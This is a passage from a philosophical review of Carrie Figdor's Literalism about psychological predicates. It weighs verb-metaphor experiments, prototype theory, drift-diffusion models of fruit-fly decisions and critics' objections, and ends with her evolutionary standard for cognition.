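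Verbs may combine so easily with new subjects because they are general, and refer to the same thing each time, or because they are adaptable, and refer to something different when the subject changes. Figdor needs "prefer" to be general, but the naming and frequency studies can't distinguish the two possibilities, because people would use the same word either way.

Experiments in which people paraphrase odd sentences come closer to doing so. King and Gentner (2022), in *Verb Metaphoric Extension Under Semantic Strain*, repeated and extended work from Gentner and France's *The Verb Mutability Effect*. They asked 109 students to paraphrase sentences such as "The daughter agreed" and "The car agreed". They call the second sentence strained because "agree" normally takes a human subject. One student wrote that the vehicle "responded well to the driver". A computer model of word meanings then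 scored how similar each paraphrase was to the original noun and verb, with 1 as the highest score. The nouns averaged 0.38 and the verbs 0.26, so the verbs had changed more. Strain lowered the verbs' score from 0.28 to 0.21 but made no significant difference to the nouns.

King and Gentner had removed word-for-word answers, such as "The candle honored" for "The lantern worshipped", which kept the verb's usual meaning. Removing them could have exaggerated the effect of strain, but the effect remained when they put all the discarded answers back.

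They also tested whether people were just choosing among senses that the verb already had. In a second experiment, with 250 students, half the nouns and half the verbs had only one or two senses in WordNet. The verbs still changed more than the nouns, and even the verbs with few senses changed more as strain increased. Other people then paraphrased the paraphrases. In 1,012 attempts, the original noun reappeared 214 times and the original verb 104 times. Two coders classified the changes in 576 of the students' paraphrases and found 165 metaphorical changes to verbs and 27 to nouns.

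This is some of the best evidence for the Metaphor view. It also weakens the case for reading "decide" literally, because people can evidently extend a verb without having a suitable sense ready. That case had looked strong because it is hard to think of an everyday behavioural sense of "decide" that biologists could have carried over to fruit flies.

People seem to change the verb's meaning in a regular way. One student paraphrased a professor's complaining as whining, another wrote that a bell that complained "rang annoyingly", and another wrote that a box that complained would not close. The second paraphrase drops the human speech, and the third also drops the sound, keeping only the idea that something is wrong. King and Gentner conclude that people change a verb only as far as they have to, giving up details tied to a particular kind of subject before abstract relations. King and Gentner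 (2023) later argued, in *Verb Metaphors are Processed as Analogies*, that people understand such metaphors by analogy. If readers treat "the neuron prefers" in this way, they drop the liking and keep only a stronger response to some inputs than to others. Wayne, the commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, said that this is roughly what his colleagues in neuroscience mean.

Figdor can answer that these experiments begin with sentences that everyone finds strained. In ordinary sentences the verbs largely kept their usual meanings, and she and her critics disagree about whether a neuron is an ordinary subject for "prefer". She might also answer, less convincingly, that the verb referred to the abstract relation all along. That is hard to believe for "complain", because a box that won't close isn't complaining.

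Researchers could investigate this by asking neuroscientists and laypeople how easy Izhikevich's sentence is to understand, which is how King and Gentner measured strain. Paraphrases alone would not settle the matter. A neuroscientist might replace "prefers" with "fires most for", but a developmental psychologist might just as readily replace it with "looks longer at", and we would not conclude that infants prefer things only metaphorically.

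### Untypical members

At the end of the article, Figdor uses prototypes to explain how neurons and people could belong to the same category. She treats human cases of preferring as the familiar prototypes, and non-human cases as equally real members that are not yet prototypical. Categories of activity seem to have typical and untypical members. In a 1983 study by Pulman, people judged striding the most representative of eight ways of walking and limping the least, but limping is still walking. In her blog post on Literalism, Figdor adds that even if we learn about minds from the human case, humans need not be the standard for what counts as having one.

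García Rodríguez develops this idea further in his No-Core view, which holds that psychological categories have no shared core. His pool of features for cognition is open-ended and includes flexible and complex behaviour, connections with beliefs and desires, conscious feeling, concepts, following the norms of a community, and fitting a mathematical model. It also includes empathy and being directly visible in behaviour, as joy is in a smile.

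Humans have all of these features. Relying on Figdor's book, García Rodríguez credits neurons with flexible behaviour, norm following and a fit with models, and plants with flexible behaviour and perhaps norm following. Neurons and plants are therefore members, though atypical ones. He thinks this also explains why laypeople may hesitate to say that a neuron prefers something, while scientists with a special interest in models do not.

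García Rodríguez first presented the No-Core view as an alternative to Literalism. He took the comparison with gold to mean that, for Figdor, all cases of a psychological capacity share an essence. Figdor replied in a short paper, *Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain* (Figdor, 2020). According to García Rodríguez, she denied believing in such essences and accepted the No-Core view. He now presents that view as a form of Literalism. He uses his comparison with atypical fruits, such as cucumbers, to argue that it does not bring back the weakened capacities that Figdor rejects.

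The comparison counts against the idea that some members of a category are lesser members, but it is less helpful for deciding what belongs to the category at all. Botanists call a cucumber a fruit because it grows from the flower and contains the seeds, no matter how little it resembles an apple. Ice cream is sweet and people eat it for dessert, like typical fruits and unlike cucumbers, but it isn't a fruit. Similarly, penguins are birds because of their ancestry. Studies of prototypes can explain why a penguin seems an odd sort of bird, but biologists need other evidence to establish that it is one.

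Neither Figdor's article nor García Rodríguez provides a comparable test for preferring. His pool of features is for cognition in general, which he says he meant as shorthand for a list of particular processes such as deciding, but some of the features fit preferring poorly. A cell could follow the norms of a community of cells without preferring anything, and flexible behaviour does not distinguish preferring from remembering. A pool for preferring might include ranking options, giving up one thing to get another, and keeping the same ranking when circumstances change. Researchers could look for each of these in neurons. If Figdor accepts the No-Core view, she does not have to find one hidden structure that neurons share with people, but she still needs a reason to think the features they share are the ones that matter. Mathematical models might supply that reason.

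## Evidence from mathematical models: the book's new argument and its critics

In *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor makes such models her main evidence. In *1. The Problem*, her first blog post on the book, she says the article argues that words for activities extend to new domains in ways that words for objects do not. The book asks the same question as the article and also favours a literal reading by default. Two chapters present scientists' uses of psychological predicates, a third makes the case for Literalism, and three more argue against the Nonsense, Metaphor and Technical views. Two later chapters discuss what Literalism would mean for psychological explanation and for morality.

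Figdor distinguishes two ways in which scientists extend a predicate to new things. They may notice that something behaves like a person or is built like one, or they may find that a mathematical model of human behaviour also fits it. Smortchkova reports that Figdor thinks the second way is better, because the first still treats humans as the standard. Figdor's example from outside psychology is the Lotka-Volterra model, which scientists developed to explain how numbers of sharks and cod rise and fall together and later applied to predators and prey on land. They applied the word "predation" along with the equations, and nobody thinks the word is a metaphor in the new cases.

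García Rodríguez notes that the book applies models to fruit flies and neurons but not to plants or bacteria. Two of the article's main claims, that plants decide and that bacteria communicate linguistically, therefore have only the kind of support that Figdor considers weaker.

Figdor also thinks psychological concepts have begun to change, as the concept of gold did when chemists discovered its atomic number, and that human capacities will become special cases rather than the standard. She doesn't expect every concept to survive, and in her post on Literalism she points out that orichalcum, a metal mentioned in ancient writings, has no place in the periodic table.

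### How the drift-diffusion model works

Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which describes a quick choice between two options, such as which of two blurred pictures shows a face. The chooser collects evidence, and the model represents the running total as a single number. The total starts at zero, halfway between two boundaries that stand for the two answers. It moves towards the correct boundary at an average rate *v*, the drift, while random noise of strength *s* pushes it back and forth. When the total reaches a boundary, the chooser gives that answer. The drift is higher for easier tasks, and the distance *a* between the boundaries is larger for more cautious choosers.

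The chance of reaching the correct boundary first is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−*av*/*s*²)).

The average decision time follows from the accuracy. If *P* is the accuracy and *T* the average time, the total moves by *vT* on average. It finishes at +*a*/2 with probability *P* and at −*a*/2 otherwise, so *vT* = (*a*/2)(2*P* − 1). With the noise set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, this gives:

| Boundary separation *a* | Drift *v* | Accuracy | Average decision time |
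|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |

A blurrier picture would lower the drift, say from 1 to 0.25, which makes the chooser slower and less accurate. Doubling the distance between the boundaries then recovers some accuracy, but decisions take nearly four times as long. People show the same trade-off when experimenters ask them to be careful rather than quick.

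### Flies choosing between odours

Scientists first used the model for people and then for monkeys and pigeons. In 2014 Shamik DasGupta and two colleagues applied it to fruit flies. They trained the flies to tell two concentrations of an odour apart and then tested them with pairs whose concentrations differed by varying amounts. The flies took longer and made more mistakes when the concentrations were closer, in quantitative agreement with the model. Flies with a mutation in *FoxP*, a gene associated with speech and motor disorders in people, were about as accurate as normal flies but slower.

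The model adds to an everyday description of the mutants' result. A lower drift alone would have made them less accurate as well as slower, so if the difference lies in how they decide, at least two quantities must have changed together. The first and last rows of the table show one way this could happen: half the drift and twice the boundary separation give the same accuracy in four times the time. The mutants might also have just walked more slowly. A 2018 follow-up, *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, dealt with this by subtracting about 1.3 seconds from each reaction time, most of it time the flies spent walking. The model's estimates of the remaining time depended on the difficulty of the choice and on the flies' genes.

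The book's other example is the temporal-difference model of learning, in which a learner predicts a reward and corrects its prediction by the difference between the expected and received rewards. Scientists have extended the model from humans and animals to neurons, along with words such as "anticipation" and "surprise", but it is not direct evidence about whether Izhikevich's resonator neuron prefers certain inputs.

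Figdor's argument from these models resembles the traditional argument that other people have minds because they behave as I do. Suppose I build the drift-diffusion model to explain my own choices and call one of its quantities "decision time". If the model also fits other people's choices, I conclude that the label refers to the same process in them as in me. When the model fits fruit flies too, Figdor sees no scientific reason to limit this conclusion to humans, since it is simpler to suppose that one kind of process fits the equations than that two different kinds do.

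### Traffic is not a liquid

Drayson replies that scientists use equations from fluid dynamics to predict the flow of cars, and nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. Quantitative models apply so widely because they leave out most features of the things they describe. If the same model fits two things well, they share a formal pattern, but we need a further reason to think they share the property that first interested us.

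She adds that the drift-diffusion model isn't even evidence that humans make decisions, because psychologists built it on the assumption that humans do and used it to learn how. Figdor therefore has to explain how the same model could be evidence that flies make decisions.

The article suggests an answer to the traffic example. "Liquid" is a noun for a kind of stuff, but "flow" is a verb, and traffic does flow. Drayson herself writes of its rate of flow. Figdor could say that the shared equations support extending the verb but not the noun, and "decide" is a verb. This is a good reply, but it works only if deciding is as general as flowing, and we can't infer that from the equations. They also describe a grain of pollen drifting in a current between two walls while water molecules jostle it, and the grain doesn't decide which wall to hit.

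Figdor accepts something close to this. According to Drayson, she says in the book that if the model fitted a body of water, we would have some evidence that the water makes decisions, but also legitimate scientific reasons to deny it. The fly presumably differs from the pollen grain because something in the fly keeps track of the odours, so its running total is about the choice it faces. If so, having the right kind of information matters as well as fitting the equations, and Figdor needs to say what kind that is.

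Drayson thinks there are similar scientific reasons to deny that flies decide, because other models of decision-making don't fit them. On one such model, a person formulates a problem, identifies a goal, retrieves options from long-term memory, picks a strategy and uses it to evaluate the options. Other models link choices to activity in the lateral intraparietal cortex, a region of the primate brain. Figdor answers in the book that such models take a very sophisticated human thinker as the standard. Drayson objects that the drift-diffusion model also began as a model of humans. She adds that information-processing models describe steps that a brain or a computer could carry out, so they are hardly biased towards humans.

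Drayson is right about the origins of the models, but her evidence against flies making decisions is weaker than it looks. If lacking a parietal cortex ruled out deciding, octopuses could not decide either, yet Drayson herself cites functionalism as a theory that lets octopuses share our mental states. Researchers have also found a neural mechanism for the flies' choices. The 2018 follow-up found that the delay before certain neurons in the flies' mushroom bodies, which process smells, fired their first spike predicted the decision time at every level of difficulty, in both normal and mutant flies. Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023), in *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, used light to give these neurons brief extra pulses of excitation while the flies were choosing. The flies decided sooner and were only slightly less accurate,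 as though they needed less evidence to decide.

This makes it hard to say that "decide" refers only to outward behaviour in flies, as the Technical-Behaviourist view holds. But it also makes the fly more like the pollen grain, since many neurons add up their inputs until they reach a threshold and fire. If that is all deciding requires, decisions happen throughout every brain. Figdor might welcome this, but her critics will probably conclude that the model describes only one part of deciding.

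The models with goals and strategies are better evidence for Drayson, though they also leave out some human decisions. Someone who judges in half a second which picture shows a face hasn't retrieved options from long-term memory, but psychologists still call the judgement a decision. The fly experiments support the claim that flies make quick perceptual decisions like this, but give much less support to the claim that a fly does what a person does when deciding whether to move house. Evidence of quick decisions may be enough for Figdor, provided that quick judgements and long deliberations are both cases of one capacity.

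Drayson's last objection is that psychological concepts need not be changing even if flies do decide. We might have found more things that decide, as we might find more planets without changing what "planet" means. Figdor's claim that the concepts are changing requires that the old ones were restricted to humans, and Drayson's points about functionalism and behaviourism count against that. Drayson also thinks that Figdor sometimes uses the models for a different purpose, as when Figdor writes that they provide "scientifically determined reference points" for predicates. If "decides" now means fitting the drift-diffusion model, then flies decide by definition, and the fly experiments no longer provide evidence for a disputed claim.

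That is a real difficulty, but the comparison with gold shows how the two jobs can be compatible. Chemists had good evidence that atomic number explains gold's colour, density and other properties before they used it to say what gold is. Figdor would need similar evidence that the process described by the drift-diffusion model explains most of what we already know about deciding. So far the model has mainly explained speed and accuracy in simple choices. This objection is largely about how much the model explains, although Figdor's 2020 reply presents Drayson's objections as being about fundamental metaphysical issues.

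### Whether the argument assumes that flies decide

García Rodríguez thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, because Figdor assumes what she should prove. She writes in the book that the fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions." Its aim was to find out whether the mutation affected their decisions. If flies make decisions, the model's good fit is a reason to think that they do so by accumulating evidence. García Rodríguez denies that it is also a reason to think that flies make decisions.

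García Rodríguez illustrates the problem with a story about the last human being, who lives among automata that look and act like people. Unaware that everyone else has died, this person wrongly concludes that the others probably have minds, since that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour. He argues that simplicity alone cannot settle whether something has a mind once we have seriously raised the possibility that it does not.

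According to García Rodríguez, Figdor replied that the comparison with other minds only supports her main argument, which is from scientific practice. When scientists extend models to new domains such as flies, she argued, they assume that flies are doing something cognitive, and they can't be faulted for not proving it first. García Rodríguez agrees that the scientists did nothing wrong. But he objects that Figdor, unlike them, is asking whether psychological predicates apply to flies, and she can't answer that by pointing out that scientists assume they do.

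The story of the automata sets too high a standard for Figdor. It shows that an inference from behaviour can fail, but so can nearly all inferences from evidence, including the one each of us makes about other people. The flies could also have failed to fit the model. If they had reacted equally fast to easy and hard pairs of odours, this would have counted against the idea that they weigh evidence. But a poor fit would probably have led the researchers to try another model of decision-making, not to conclude that flies don't make decisions. So García Rodríguez is right that the experiment hardly tested the assumption that mattered most to Figdor.

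How much this weakens Figdor's argument depends on which conclusion she is defending. The scientists' assumption that flies make decisions is relevant to what they mean by "decide", since people who assume this are not using the word as a metaphor. García Rodríguez says that this would merely repeat the premise, which seems too harsh because the Metaphor view denies the premise. But Anti-Exceptionalism is a claim about flies, and the scientists' assumption is not enough to establish it.

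### Homunculi and moral status

Applying psychological predicates to neurons raises an old worry. Explaining how a person thinks by supposing that there are little thinkers (homunculi) in the head leaves the homunculi's own thinking unexplained. Many philosophers avoid this by breaking each capacity into simpler and "stupider" ones until nothing intelligent is left. Figdor denies that this is necessary. Planets and atoms both rotate, and physicists explain rotation with laws that hold at both levels, without reducing it to something that isn't rotation. Figdor calls modern homunculi "idle posits" in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*.

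Smortchkova answers with the example of colour, which scientists arguably explain by how objects reflect light and not by the colours of their parts. She concludes that we have to judge case by case which capacities need a more basic explanation. That seems right, because the example of rotation shows only that the same activity can occur in a whole and in its parts, not that deciding is such an activity. In the comments on Figdor's post about Literalism, Luke Roelofs suggested that a psychological predicate applies only to the largest system that satisfies it, which would exclude neurons. Figdor rejected this rule and again appealed to rotation.

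Literalism also seems to threaten our moral boundaries, since many people think that psychological capacities give a creature moral status. Figdor replies that moral status could depend on what is special about the human forms of these capacities, so nothing has to change in the short term. In the long run, though, she expects Literalism to weaken the habit of putting humans first. Smortchkova found this "a bit underwhelming". She argues that if flies really have the capacities, the case for extending moral status becomes stronger now. Figdor's later work moves in this direction. According to an abstract on her PhilPeople profile, *Carrie Figdor*, a 2020 paper of hers criticises ranking all humans above all other animals because of their superior minds, and argues that this resembles common justifications of discrimination among humans.

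### A standard from evolutionary biology

Since 2022 Figdor has proposed a different way to tell whether two species have the same ability. Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, adopts biologists' distinction between characters and phenotypes. A phenotype is a trait as it occurs in an individual or a species, such as the human canine tooth. A character is a trait that biologists define across species using their evolutionary history. The narwhal's tusk looks nothing like a human canine, but both express the canine tooth character. According to Figdor (2024), in *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, the tooth's development and position in the jaw help define the character, but its size does not.

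Two species can share a trait without inheriting it from a common ancestor, since it may have evolved more than once. But biologists must not define the trait by one species' version of it. People once thought menopause was unique to humans, and later learned that killer whales and pilot whales have it too. They could discover this because the definition of menopause didn't require a human lifespan. Figdor wants psychologists to define memory, language and other abilities the same way.

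In 2022, as in the 2014 article, Figdor rejects humans as the standard and denies that other species have less than "full-fledged" abilities. Her 2022 position is much stricter, however. In 2014 she read reports about plants and bacteria literally by default. In 2022 she criticises the "freewheeling" use of functional definitions to ascribe cognition to such organisms, and warns that it may pick out only superficial similarities. The two positions are consistent, since a report can be literal and still false. But the new standard makes the model argument less persuasive, because flies and humans could fit the same equations even if their ways of choosing expressed different characters.

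Figdor's new standard also provides little help with neurons. Smortchkova distinguishes between extending a predicate horizontally, from humans to other organisms, and vertically, from humans to their parts. The new standard is designed for horizontal comparisons. Neurons can have characters, since biologists recognise characters at every level from genes to behaviour. But an infant is a whole organism and a neuron is a kind of part, and a method for comparing species does not tell us when the two have the same ability. The closest idea in biology is the repetition of a character within one organism, as with the vertebrae of the neck, and Figdor sets it aside in the 2022 paper.

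Figdor does not say in that paper whether her earlier cases would meet the new standard. She cites the book only to support the point that it is often unclear which abilities scientists ascribe to non-humans when they use familiar psychological terms. The abstract of a 2023 paper comes closer to the issue. It distinguishes human-centred, computational and evolutionary ways of thinking about cognition, and describes their relationship as "still in flux". The drift-diffusion model seems to belong to the computational way of thinking, and Figdor's work since 2022 to the evolutionary one.

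Figdor has said less about artificial systems. A footnote in the article leaves open whether psychological predicates apply to them, and in 2018 she wrote that restricting the predicates to biology "may well be temporary" given advances in artificial intelligence. Her evolutionary standard is hard to apply to machines, which need not evolve. In the description of a 2026 research project, *Biological Modality and the Mind/Body Problem*, she says it seems premature to rule out cognition and consciousness in artificial devices. In *The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem* (2026), she discusses how comparative research on minds affects claims about whether artificial consciousness is possible.
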